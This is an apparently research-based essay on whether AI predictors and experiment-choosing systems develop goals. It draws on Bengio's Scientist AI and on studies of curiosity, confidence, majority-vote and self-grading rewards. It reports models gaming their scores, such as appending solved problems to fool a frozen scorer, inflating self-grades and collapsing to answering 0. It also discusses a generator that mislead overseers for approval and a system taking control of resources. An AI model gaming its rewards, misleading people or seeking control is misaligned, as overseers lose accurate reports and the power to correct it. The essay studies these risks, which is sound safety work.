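Risk is how far the states the agent predicts under the plan differ from the states it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable its observations would be even if it knew the hidden states and how the world works. Novelty is how much it expects to learn about how the world works.

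Ambiguity can still pull the agent towards something like a dark room. Suppose it is undecided between theories A and B, and it can use either an instrument that is right 90% of the time or one that it knows has jammed. The risk is the same for both, so the agent chooses the one with the lower total of ambiguity minus novelty. The working instrument has an ambiguity of 0.47 bits and a novelty of 0.53, for a total of −0.06. The jammed one has zero for both, so the agent narrowly prefers the working instrument. But if the working instrument were right only 80% of the time, its ambiguity would be 0.72 and its novelty 0.28, for a total of 0.44. The agent would then choose the jammed instrument because its reading is predictable, even though it knows it would learn nothing.

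### Forecasts that people act on

An AI system that only answers questions can still influence the world, because people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that if such a system maximised the long-run accuracy of its predictions, it might do well by making the world more predictable. For example, a system that forecast a town's traffic every day would do better if its advice led the council to close every road but one. The prediction-seeking agent with a delusion box had the same incentive to make its observations predictable, but it could do so by controlling its own inputs instead of changing the world around it.

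Even a system with no long-run plans can influence what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, and machine-learning researchers now study them as performative prediction. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week. If the figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. A published forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be correct.

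The Brier score favors the forecast of 99% over the forecast of 10%. By the formula p(1 − p), their expected penalties are about 0.01 and 0.09. A system that chose its forecast for accuracy would announce the bank's collapse and cause it. It would do so only because that outcome is more certain, and if calm depositors had made the bank completely safe, it would have reassured them.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. A predictor that ignores the effects of its forecasts will make systematic errors, but one that accounts for them may have an incentive to pick whichever forecast brings about a world that fits it.

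Their main remedy is to make training "consequence invariant". Training must produce the same predictor, through the same updates, whatever preferences one might have about the effects of its predictions. If training gives the system no information about which predictions led to good or bad results, the system can't learn to aim for those results. Consequence invariance rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, and also training for expected *future* accuracy, the objective that would favour closing the roads.

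Training on a fixed set of data partly achieves this, because nothing the system does during training changes the data. The system may still learn from old newspapers that forecasts can start bank runs, which it needs to know to understand banks, but training does not reward it for starting one.

Another part of the remedy is to score each answer separately. Emily's bribe worked because she could give up accuracy about one child to gain it about ten others. If each belief were scored separately, and she could not trade one score against another, denying the child in front of her would only raise her penalty from 0 to 1. Likewise, a system scored on one question at a time has no reason to give a bad answer now to make later questions easier. Bengio and colleagues would also have the system begin each question with no memory of earlier ones, so that it could not carry a plan from one answer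 to the next.

This doesn't help with Bob at the chasm or the bank forecast, where one belief affects the very fact it is about. For such cases, the 2025 proposal changes the question. A user could ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody ever saw the answer, perhaps because the computer deletes it at once. A forecast that nobody reads can't fulfil itself, so the system has no self-fulfilling forecasts to choose between.

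But the answer may become wrong once somebody reads it. Suppose rumours are already spreading and the bank has a 60% chance of failing if the system gives no answer. The system correctly answers 60%, the newspapers print it, depositors panic, and the chance rises to 99%. Bengio and colleagues would again use their second copy of the system, which would leave the answer unchanged but check whether revealing it would do harm. In this case it should flag the answer as harmful to reveal.

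Fornasiere and colleagues instead ask what the probability would be *if the system were to output* each of several numbers. For the original bank, the answer should be 10% if the system were to output 10%, and 99% if it were to output either 60% or 99%. The system can report all these effects without choosing among them.

Somebody still has to decide which forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the consistent forecast that commits to the least about the future. If that means the less certain one, the rule selects 10% over 99% and the bank probably survives. But if the bank had a 1% chance of failing when depositors stayed calm and a 90% chance when they panicked, the same rule would select 90%, and publishing that forecast would start the run. Ignoring consequences keeps the system from steering events towards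 a goal of its own, but it also means the system can't be relied on to prevent a disaster.

The bank also shows one reason why answering such questions accurately is still an open problem. Historical records contain the forecasts that people published and what happened next, but not what would have happened to the same bank on the same day after a different forecast or none. A system could estimate this from similar banks, but forecasters usually predict a collapse when a bank is already in trouble, so it may be difficult to tell from the records alone how much damage the forecast did.

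### Caring how predictable the world is

The doctor who only wanted to know whether her patients were cured had no reason to treat them. If she has to forecast their recovery, she can have a reason to affect it. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of recovering. Even a forecaster who knows this probability exactly has an expected penalty of 0.24. A drug would raise the chance to 90% and reduce the penalty to 0.09, while withdrawing all care would lower the chance to 1% and the penalty to 0.01. If she wants only an accurate forecast, she should withdraw care. If a better drug made recovery certain, she should prescribe it instead.

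Accuracy is a goal about the world by the test of varying the fact while holding the belief fixed, since a forecaster who predicts that a patient will live gets a worse score if he dies. But accuracy doesn't require life rather than death. Swapping the two outcomes in both her forecasts and the hospital would leave every score the same. If she can influence the world, she wants it to be predictable for the sake of accuracy.

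That is enough to make her goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because she prefers some outcomes in her environment to others. She would rather have a patient who is certain to die than one who will probably live. A predictor trained on old hospital records can't change outcomes to match its forecasts, because those patients have already recovered or died. It can only change the forecasts. It could improve the match by changing outcomes if its score came to depend on events that its answers can still affect.

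## What has happened when AI systems were scored on their own internal states?

Most of the agents described so far were theoretical or ran only in small simulated mazes. But researchers have also trained video-game-playing agents and language models on scores that depend on the system's own predictions, confidence or beliefs. They usually tracked an outside measure too, such as game points or correct answers, so we can see when the two rose together and when they diverged.

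### Curiosity and the noisy television

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning agent for its own prediction errors, which should be largest in places it has not explored. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained such agents with no other reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. At each step, a neural network predicted a compressed version of the next image, and the agent's reward was the squared error of that prediction. The network kept learning, so familiar scenes soon stopped producing reward.

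The agents never received the game score during training, but in most games it rose anyway. Two versions of the agent beat random play in 75% and 70% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as more are removed. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so staying alive and hitting bricks produced the most prediction error. Burda and colleagues suggest that scores rose partly because game designers arrange games so that progress leads to new sights. Where new sights had little to do with points, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

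They also built a 3D maze containing a television that the agent could control, which let it reward itself without making progress through the maze. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that watching random images teaches the agent nothing useful, but that its prediction error is highest while it watches and never falls. Orseau had predicted that his surprise-seeking agent would be drawn to static in the same way.

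One remedy was to have the network predict features of the *present* image instead of the next one. A television that flipped between a few pictures would then lose its appeal, though one that showed an endless series of new pictures could still hold the agent forever. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, instead had the network forecast how much of its own error would be due to chance, and subtracted that from the reward:

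reward = (actual − predicted)² − predicted variance

If a dot is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best prediction leaves a squared error of 0.25. Once the network has learned that the variance is also 0.25, the agent gets no reward from the dot. In simulated mazes of four and six rooms, the new agent and an ordinary curious agent explored about equally well without a television, but only the new agent explored much of the maze when there was one.

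In these experiments, one network computed the score and another part of the system chose the actions. Training reduced the network's prediction errors, but it rewarded the other part for finding situations that increased them. The agent couldn't raise its score by becoming more confident, and each prediction was checked against the actual next image. So the score failed only where errors persisted for a reason other than ignorance.

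### Language models rewarded for confidence

Developers often train language models to reason by having them attempt a maths problem several times and rewarding the attempts that reach the right answer, which requires somebody to know that answer. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded the model for its own confidence, using a measure they call self-certainty. At each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Self-certainty measures how far those probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the whole response.

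With a vocabulary of only two words, self-certainty is 0.74 bits when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 2.33 bits when they are 99% and 1%. Compared with a 50/50 split, entropy would fall by 0.53 and 0.92 bits, respectively. Self-certainty can rise without limit, but entropy can't fall below zero. Neither measure depends on whether the words are true.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 7,500 maths problems and compared it with a copy rewarded for right answers. The table shows the percentage of problems each solved on two maths tests.

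| Test and reward | Before training | After 10 steps | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, rewarded for confidence | 67.3 | 81.1 | 79.2 |
| GSM8K, rewarded for right answers | 67.3 | 75.8 | 82.6 |
| MATH500, rewarded for confidence | 54.4 | 61.8 | 61.2 |
| MATH500, rewarded for right answers | 54.4 | 59.6 | 63.6 |

The model rewarded for confidence learned faster at first and finished only slightly behind the copy rewarded for right answers. It also improved from 9.3% to 15.3% on a programming test, while the other copy fell to 8.5%. It made these gains even though its reward contained no information about which answers were right. But on both maths tests it scored slightly lower at the end than after ten steps, while the other copy kept improving.

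Zhao and colleagues also compared two ways of computing the score. When a frozen copy of the original model measured confidence, the model in training began, after about 100 steps, to add an extra, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This text was very predictable to the frozen copy, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model in training scored its own confidence, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that letting the score change along with the model prevents this kind of exploitation.

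It does not prevent a slower decline. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, gave the same model the same kind of reward on the same set of problems. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in 20 steps, then fell to 45.4% by step 80. With either of two rewards for low entropy, the model broke down completely within 40 steps.

There were exceptions. A model with extensive prior mathematical training rose from 26.5% to 77.9% on GSM8K under the confidence reward and had not declined by step 80. A larger general model rewarded for low entropy rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500, but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on a harder competition test.

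Much of the early improvement came from the model learning to stop and put its answer in a box, rather than from better mathematics. Before confidence training, 67 of 496 answers were in the wrong format, and 31 of those were otherwise correct. After 20 steps, only three were in the wrong format, but the number of correct answers, ignoring format, had barely changed, from 291 to 289. By step 40 it had fallen to 261. (Zhang and colleagues give 235 in their text, but their breakdown and their accuracy figure both imply 261.)

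One example shows how rewarding a model for confidence can first help and then hurt. The model had to divide one polynomial by another and give the remainder, −13x + 3. Before training, it found the answer but kept rechecking the sign and the layout until it ran out of space. After 40 training steps, it worked the problem through and answered correctly. After 80, it added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x in the last line, got −5x instead of −13x, and finished without checking. Words like "but", "wait" and "maybe" had become rarer during training. They appear where the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, so a reward for confidence discourages them.

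He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards of this kind and found that performance eventually declined in nearly all settings, though in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole response favoured short responses, because every extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. If each word has a probability of 90%, a ten-word response has a probability of 35% and a twenty-word response 12%. Rewarding low average entropy encouraged repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

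### Agreement with oneself

A related method scores agreement between a model's answers. The model attempts a problem several times, the most common final answer counts as correct, and every attempt that reached it earns a reward. The score therefore measures how concentrated the model's answers are, again without checking whether they are true.

Such training can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each of three problems and gives the right one 60%, 60% and 30% of the time, for an average of 50%. Training pushes the model towards whichever answer it already gives more often. If this continues until the model always gives the same answer to each problem, it will be right 100%, 100% and 0% of the time, and its average will rise to 67%. But if it had started at 60%, 40% and 40%, its average would fall from 47% to 33%. The agreement score ends at 100% in both cases.

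He et al. found that training on majority votes at first worked as well as training on correct answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to collapse. Another run used 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority votes were wrong. The model became more consistent in its wrong answers to those problems, yet it still improved on two separate maths competitions. This weakens the case for treating better outside performance as evidence that a score tracks the truth, because here the training was rewarding mistakes.

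In extreme cases a model can give the same answer to everything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions by majority vote, with two examples from step 846. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a certain concentration, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula, then also answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so it received full reward both times.

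Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why more problems make this more likely. Some of a model's parameters affect its answer to only one problem, while others shift all its answers, for example towards a particular number. With N problems, each supplies 1/N of the training signal, so the separate answers settle more slowly as N grows. A shared shift gets signal from every problem, so its growth rate does not depend on N. More problems therefore give a small shared bias more time to grow before the separate answers settle.

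In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, the model votes three times, and the average push towards an answer that it gives with probability p is

F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This push is strongest, at about 0.096, when p is 79%. In the simulations, all the problems collapsed onto one answer once

λ² × N × ln(0.096 / F(p)) > 2.6

where λ is the strength of the shared shift. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts out giving its preferred answer to each problem 60% of the time, the limit is about 370 problems. At 70% it is about 1,900. A model that starts above 79% does not collapse however many problems there are, because a small shared shift shrinks instead of growing.

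Ding also tested the idea on a small network built like a language model. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which supports the proposed mechanism. But the formula's predictions were much less reliable for this network, underestimating how often it would collapse.

### Models that grade themselves

A model's stated opinion of its own work is a more direct inner score than confidence or agreement, which are by-products of its answers. Africa and Ting, whose theorem about manipulable rewards came up earlier, trained two language models under three conditions. In the first, the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's grade was used as the reward.

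The largest effect came when Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. The outside score came from an automatic comparison with reference summaries. When the model's own grade was the reward, that grade rose to about 0.95, while the outside score stayed around 0.05. When the outside score was the reward instead, it was about 0.20.

Some of this inflation did not come from the reward. On summaries, the self-grade exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 when it set the reward and by about 0.55 when it had no effect on the reward. The gap was much smaller, about 0.20, when the models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Africa and Ting also found that the other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades on simple sums but still got about 75% of them right. Inflating its grades did not require it to get worse at arithmetic, but left it with no incentive to improve.

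He and colleagues found a case in which self-grading worked. Their models played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The reward was the models' own judgement of whether their solutions were correct. Around step 200, this judgement became less accurate as the models began to exploit it, but its accuracy then recovered. The proportion of puzzles they actually solved kept rising, and a version that was better at following instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

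They classify this as an *external* reward because arithmetic is easy to check. A calculator would have given an external reward, but this verdict came from the model and depended on it continuing to check properly. The fall at step 200 shows that this was not guaranteed. Still, it is easier to check whether an expression equals 24 than to judge how good a summary is, so it was harder for a generous grade to pass as a reasonable one.

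### Choosing questions by expected information

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied how language models choose what evidence to collect, which none of the models discussed so far did. They used a version of Battleship in which a captain tries to hit hidden ships and can ask yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board.

Their system used a language model to suggest questions, but a separate program scored them. The program kept a sample of boards that fitted everything known so far, translated each question into computer code, and ran the code on every board in the sample. If a fraction p of the boards (weighted by probability) gave the answer "yes", and the partner answered wrongly with probability ε, the expected gain was

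H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with that chance of "yes". A partner who is wrong 10% of the time is like the 90% instrument, so a question that splits the boards evenly is worth 0.53 bits.

This selection raised the average gain per question by up to 0.227 bits. The model Llama-4-Scout had been wasting 18.5% of its questions on things it could already have worked out, and selection almost eliminated these. With all the improvements in place, its win rate against human players also rose from 8% to 82%. Better questions explain only part of that rise, because Grand and colleagues also improved how the system aimed its shots and decided when to shoot.

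Battleship is an unusually safe setting for an information score. The rules determine exactly which boards are possible, so the true board is always one the program could consider. The program also updates its beliefs by a fixed formula that allows for mistaken answers. The captain uses information to hit ships, so a question is worth asking only if it improves the next shot enough.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, using hypotheses from published biology data, such as whether a certain drug makes a gene less active in a line of cancer cells. For each hypothesis, the system could reveal the results of 16 related experiments, one at a time. In some versions, a language model chose which to reveal. Others used a forecasting model to simulate the possible results of each experiment, then chose the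 experiment with the highest expected information gain.

To compare the methods fairly, Igoe and colleagues used one fixed belief model to measure how much each chosen experiment reduced uncertainty. The first experiment chosen by the best explicit calculation reduced it by 0.155 bits, about 2.5 times the 0.062 bits achieved by the best of the leading language models when asked directly. A random choice reduced it by 0.023 bits.

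The advantage was much smaller when Igoe and colleagues used an outside standard, how much probability the belief model gave to the *correct* conclusion. On this measure, the calculation needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice, but it only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5, one of the language models they asked directly. In the drug experiments, one of three areas they studied, the best calculation and the best leading model were statistically tied even on information gain.

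There are at least two reasons to be cautious about the scores in bits. The winning method made its choices using forecasts from Ibis0, the same family of models that supplied the scores, which probably gave it an advantage. The belief model that did the scoring also overreacted to evidence. Igoe and colleagues estimate that its updates, measured in log odds, should have been only 0.41 times as large on average. For example, a move from 50% to 80% would count as a gain of 0.28 bits, but the corrected update would stop at 64%, a gain of only 0.06 bits. Scoring every method with one fixed model makes the methods comparable, but the scores can still overstate how much was learned.

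### Where the scores stayed tied to the facts

The table sets the cases side by side according to what the training or selection was able to change.

| Score | What the system could change | Performance from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Which scenes it visited | Rose in most games, but not at the television |
| Confidence or low entropy | The text and the confidence in it | Usually rose, then fell |
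| Majority vote | All the votes | Rose, then fell when there were many problems |
| Self-grade for summaries | The grade | Stayed very low |
| Self-check of arithmetic | The solution and the model that checked it | Rose |
| Information gain in Battleship | Which question it asked | Rose |
| Information gain in biology | Which experiment it revealed | Slightly better than the best leading model |

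The approach worked best for selecting questions and experiments, where the system could change which evidence it received but not how that evidence determined its score. For example, asking a question about ships doesn't change the list of possible boards. In the confidence, voting and summary experiments, training changed the same outputs that were used to calculate the reward, so the model could get a higher reward without learning anything.

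Freezing whatever computes the score is not enough. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the model exploited a frozen scorer within about 100 steps. The belief model in the biology study was frozen too, but nothing trained against it, and each method only picked from 16 real experiments. A system that could design millions of experiments, or learn from thousands of rounds of scoring, would be more likely to find the ones to which the belief model overreacts. A system that treated the jammed instrument's readings as accurate had the same incentive to use it.

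Including the truth in the score made a clearer difference. Igoe and colleagues built their forecasters by training a language model to state the probability that a hypothesis was correct, and rewarded it for a low Brier score against the published data. This also scores the system's belief, but a confident mistake gets no reward. Leading models without this training had done no better than always answering 50%. All the trained versions beat that baseline in each of the three areas, on hypotheses they had not seen. The model could not change the real results in the data set, so its confidence could rise only as far as the evidence supported.

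These comparisons involve different models, tasks and lengths of training, so they can't isolate one cause. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that changed a single thing, such as whether a self-grade affected the reward or whether a network had a shared direction. They show that a score's connection to outside performance depends on what training can alter. They don't show how long that connection will last, and early results can mislead, since the confidence rewards looked very good for the first 20 steps.

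### What the systems wanted

Reward can strengthen a tendency in a model without being what the tendency aims at. Most of these experiments measured only the tendency, so they don't establish whether the model wants the reward, even when its reward rises while its accuracy falls, which can make it look as if it does.

In Africa and Ting's study, the models received the same instructions whether or not their grades affected the reward. When high grades earned more reward, training made them more common, and this would have happened whether or not the models had any idea that a reward existed. Even the model that added a solved problem to its answers, which may look more cunning, could have done so by chance at first and then more often as the reward rose, the way a rat can learn to press a bar.

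The curious game players avoided dying, which an observer could easily mistake for a desire to survive. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so death was just another change of scene to the agents. They avoided it because it sent them back to the start of the game, which was familiar and therefore gave little reward. If the start had been different every time, the same reward might have favoured dying often.

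To find out whether a system has a score as its goal, we would have to separate the score from the habits that earned it. Suppose a model had learned to answer 0 to every science question, and we told it that only the answer 7 would now earn a reward. A model that sought the reward should switch to 7, while one acting from habit would keep answering 0. If it switched, we would still need to rule out that it was only following what sounded like an instruction. None of these experiments included such a test.

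Even if a model clearly preferred to give itself high grades, that would not show why. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it, even when the grades don't affect its reward. The inflated grades would then be a means to a goal about the world outside the model.

The question is easier for the systems that selected experiments, because their designers wrote the selection rule and we don't have to infer it from behaviour. The language models in these systems supply forecasts of results and beliefs about the hypothesis, which they could do without preferring any experiment to another. If anything in such a system pursues information, it is the forecasts combined with the selection rule.

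## Does choosing experiments give a predictor a goal about the world?

The 2025 plan for the Scientist AI similarly combines forecasts with a rule for choosing experiments. Bengio and colleagues wanted to show that a predictor could help with experimental science without becoming a reinforcement learning agent. They describe choosing experiments as one of the system's applications, separate from its core design.

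The plan is a cycle that begins with the system assigning probabilities to the theories that could explain a set of observations. A theory is more probable if it fits the data better, and each extra bit needed to describe it halves its starting probability. There are too many possible experiments to list, so a network called the experiment generator proposes candidates.

A second network first learns from simulated results to estimate an experiment's information gain. The generator then learns to propose experiments in proportion to their estimated gain. People run or simulate the proposed experiments, and the results are added to the observations for the next round.

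Before that, another copy of the Scientist AI checks each proposed experiment for danger. A written safety rule can mean several things, so the copy works out the plausible interpretations. It then estimates the probability that the experiment would break the rule under at least one of them, and rejects the experiment if that probability exceeds a threshold.

### A scientist who stays out of the laboratory

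In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues gave a description of the Scientist AI that sounds quite different. They write that it performs no experiments and has no desire for understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it "rests in that ambiguity" and averages over both. They also write that it has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", and that users have no channel for giving it one.

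The part about performing experiments fits the 2025 plan, in which people do the laboratory work. The part about resting in ambiguity is harder to reconcile with that plan, because the plan's experiment generator is meant to find experiments that would distinguish A from B. If "the Scientist AI" means everything in the 2025 plan, the two accounts conflict.

More likely, they describe different components. Fornasiere and colleagues divide the system into an estimator, which gives probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses and explanations rather than experiments. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio likewise compares the predictor to a theoretical scientist and says of planning experiments that "we can use that later". On this reading, the 2025 experiment generator is now something people might build on top of the Scientist AI.

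The claim about users is too strong, though. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could be safe if users could ask only factual questions, and none about how agents behave. A user could still ask how likely theory A is, and how likely an instrument is to point to A if A is true and if B is true. If the answers are 50%, 90% and 10%, a spreadsheet can calculate an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. The user can then ask the same questions about a second instrument and rank the two. The predictor still has no drive of its own, but the predictor and the spreadsheet together now choose experiments by information gain.

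### Ranking what to do to a lake

Suppose a town's lake fills with algae every summer. Theory A is that phosphorus feeds the algae, and theory B is that nitrogen does. The two are equally likely. A laboratory can add each nutrient to jars of lake water and see which jars turn green. This test points to the correct theory 90% of the time. Somebody has assembled the whole 2025 system and asks it what to do.

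There is a good case that this system has a goal about the world. Adding phosphorus to a jar and leaving the jar alone are different events, and the system ranks one above the other because of what it predicts will follow. Its beliefs about the lake also won't become more precise unless someone acts.

The description also helps an observer predict the system. Levine draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating something as having beliefs and goals when this helps explain what it does. Someone who knew only the system's beliefs, and that it sought information, could often guess its next suggestion. King counts machines that choose experiments and revise their hypotheses as "integrated scientific agents", but not models that only predict, since people usually give them their problem, data and measure of success.

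The case against starts from the fact that the system scores equally well whether the answer is nitrogen or phosphorus. The jars also matter to it only as a way to settle its belief, so the jar test would lose its value if someone found a convincing answer in an old notebook. Phosphorus in a jar matters to the system only as a means, just as Alice wants her father to be healthy only because she thinks it makes her mother happy.

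Both arguments are partly right. The system has preferences about what people do to jars, but only as a means of changing its beliefs. Its final goal is still a belief goal by the test of varying the fact while holding the belief fixed. But someone who lives by the lake has more reason to ask about the means than about the final goal, because the means will affect the lake.

### Critics and replies

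Some critics would call the system an agent even before it proposed an experiment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classifies a question-answering machine that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text, though one with less control over events than usual. The experiment generator meets that standard, but so would a program that published only tomorrow's rainfall forecast. Meeting it shows that a system can affect the world, but gives very little evidence of what the system is trying to achieve.

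Other critics doubt that a passive predictor would be good enough. The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the best way to do science is usually to seek out information as an agent would. It also raises the worry that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an AI agent to do it. An older essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues on economic grounds that AIs confined to inference will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act. If these critics are right, people will be tempted to build a system with goals around the predictor, but that doesn't show that the predictor itself has goals.

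Bengio and his co-authors accept much of this. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they answer the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments and gather information by separating the question of who acts from the question of which component must stay free of goals. The actor can be a person or a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the predictor and follows "explicit, audited criteria". *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same division, in which the scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the predictor forecasts what those actions would do. The podcast host Robert Wiblin asked Bengio whether the design was more consistent with agency than people had appreciated. Bengio said yes, and that people had missed this partly because of how he had presented the design.

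This reply is convincing about the predictor. A set of probabilities doesn't acquire a goal because somebody uses it to sort a list. But the question about goals now applies to the scaffold, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agentic scaffolds outside their argument. Their one condition is that, for any learned component that picks which tools to use, success should mean an improvement in how well the predictor meets its training objective, not some effect in the world. That is a goal about the system's own internal state, and the lake is a means to it.

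### A jar or the whole lake

The laboratory could instead spread phosphorus over one half of the lake and nitrogen over the other, with a barrier between them, and see which half turns green. This trial is more realistic than the jars and points to the correct theory 91% of the time instead of 90%, so it provides 0.56 bits of information instead of 0.53. It would also close the town's water supply for two months.

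| Experiment | Theory it points to | Information gain | Water supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jars | A | 0.53 bits | Open |
| Jars | B | 0.53 bits | Open |
| Whole lake | A | 0.56 bits | Closed for two months |
| Whole lake | B | 0.56 bits | Closed for two months |

The case against is correct that the result of each experiment makes no difference to the score. But the lake trial scores highest, by 0.03 bits, so the system chooses it. The town loses its water whether A or B is right, so the system's neutrality between the two theories doesn't protect the town.

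The definition of goal-directedness that LawZero uses doesn't handle this example well. Under that definition, a goal-directed system prefers one outcome in its environment to another, *all else being equal*. If two experiments were each worth 0.56 bits and only one closed the water supply, the system would rank them equally, so it has no preference about the water in this sense. Yet it would still close the supply to gain 0.03 bits. The definition covers a system that wants the town to have water and one that wants it to have none, but not one that gives the water no weight. The experience machine raised the same difficulty for formulas that leave out reality.

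The system does seem to prefer some outcomes, namely those in which an informative experiment has taken place, and in that sense it is goal-directed. But "an informative experiment has taken place" describes the world only by its effect on the system's beliefs, and a designer who checked whether the system favoured phosphorus or nitrogen would find nothing wrong.

Proposing experiments in proportion to their gain reduces the problem a little. With only these two options, the generator would propose the lake trial 51% of the time and the jars 49%, whereas a rule that always took the highest score would choose the trial every time. But how much this helps depends on how many versions of each experiment the generator can describe. With 1,000 versions of the lake trial and only ten of the jar test, about 99% of its proposals would be lake trials. And if the laboratory asked for 20 proposals and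 carried out the one with the highest estimate, the result would be close to always choosing the highest score.

### Who carries out the experiment

In the 2025 plan, a person reads the proposal before anything happens to the lake. Her judgement doesn't change how the rule ranks the experiments, but she cares about things the rule leaves out. She probably drinks the water, for example, or knows people who do.

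A self-driving laboratory selects experiments, runs them with robots and analyses the results without her. King traces these laboratories back to Eve, a robot that screened compounds for early drug discovery, and warns that AI scientists could connect scientific reasoning "directly to dangerous physical actions". Given the same ranking and beliefs, a robot that controlled a fertiliser pump would start the trial.

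Keeping people involved works only if the system has no reason to influence them, which depends on where its score comes from. In the 2025 plan, the score comes from simulated results, so the generator gets full credit for a promising experiment even if nobody performs it. This weakens one argument that the system has a goal about the world, namely that it can score well only if something happens outside it.

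Suppose the designers instead rewarded the generator for the gain they measured after each proposal, and counted a rejected proposal as zero. If people carry out 80% of the jar proposals and 10% of the lake proposals, the average reward is 0.42 bits for the jars and 0.06 for the lake, so training favours the jars. But if a description that leaves out the water supply gets people to approve 90% of lake trials, the average for the lake rises to 0.51 bits, and training favours the misleading description.

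The second generator learns from what people do, so training can give it a tendency to influence them. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of feedback when training the predictor. To keep the generator harmless, a designer would have to extend the ban to it, and it would then never learn from experience which of its proposals had been useful.

The answer also depends on whether the planner's model of the world includes the planner. *Tools want to become agents*, another older essay, describes asking an AI for the best plan to reach a goal using the resources of the people who control it. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else they have, so the best plan might put it in charge. In the lake example, the plan might give the system direct control of the sensors and more computing time to analyse their readings. The 2025 proposal to leave the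 system's own computations out of the world it plans in removes its reason to tamper with its evidence, and would also rule out these options.

### One experiment or a long programme

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state that keeps track of it, and they designed the Scientist AI to start every question afresh. They also explained that someone could turn it into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question. The cycle of experiments does something similar more slowly. Each round's results enter the data, and the next round's proposals depend on them, so the data set carries information between rounds that the predictor itself does not retain.

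In his talk, Bengio suggests measuring the difference this makes by counting the bits needed to specify the choices that reach a goal. If one move in 100 is good at each turn of a game of Go, and a player needs 100 good moves in a row, random play succeeds with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, or about 664 bits. These bits measure how selective the choices are, not anyone's uncertainty about the lake. Picking the single best of 100 experiments takes 6.6 bits. Doing so for 100 rounds takes about 664 bits, the same as in the Go example, even if the system never looks more than one experiment ahead.

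Bengio also counts a system as agentic only if it reaches its goals despite chance and opposition. A generator that looks one step ahead does poorly by this standard. If the town refuses the lake trial, the generator draws its next proposal from the same distribution and does nothing to persuade the town.

Looking only one step ahead is therefore a safeguard, but it makes for poor science. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) studies the case where the best measurement requires something that nobody has built yet. Building a microscope does not itself reveal anything about a cell, so a rule that scores each action by the information it returns gives that step a zero and ranks any measurement already available above it, however weak.

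Their mathematical example has a weak test, a series of tools that must be built in order, and an exact test that requires all of them. Suppose the weak test is right 51% of the time and costs 1 unit. Each reading gives about 0.0003 bits of information, so becoming 99% sure would take around 5,600 readings on average. If there are two tools at 3 units each and the exact test costs 1, building both tools and running the exact test settles the question for 7 units, but the one-step rule still chooses the weak test every time.

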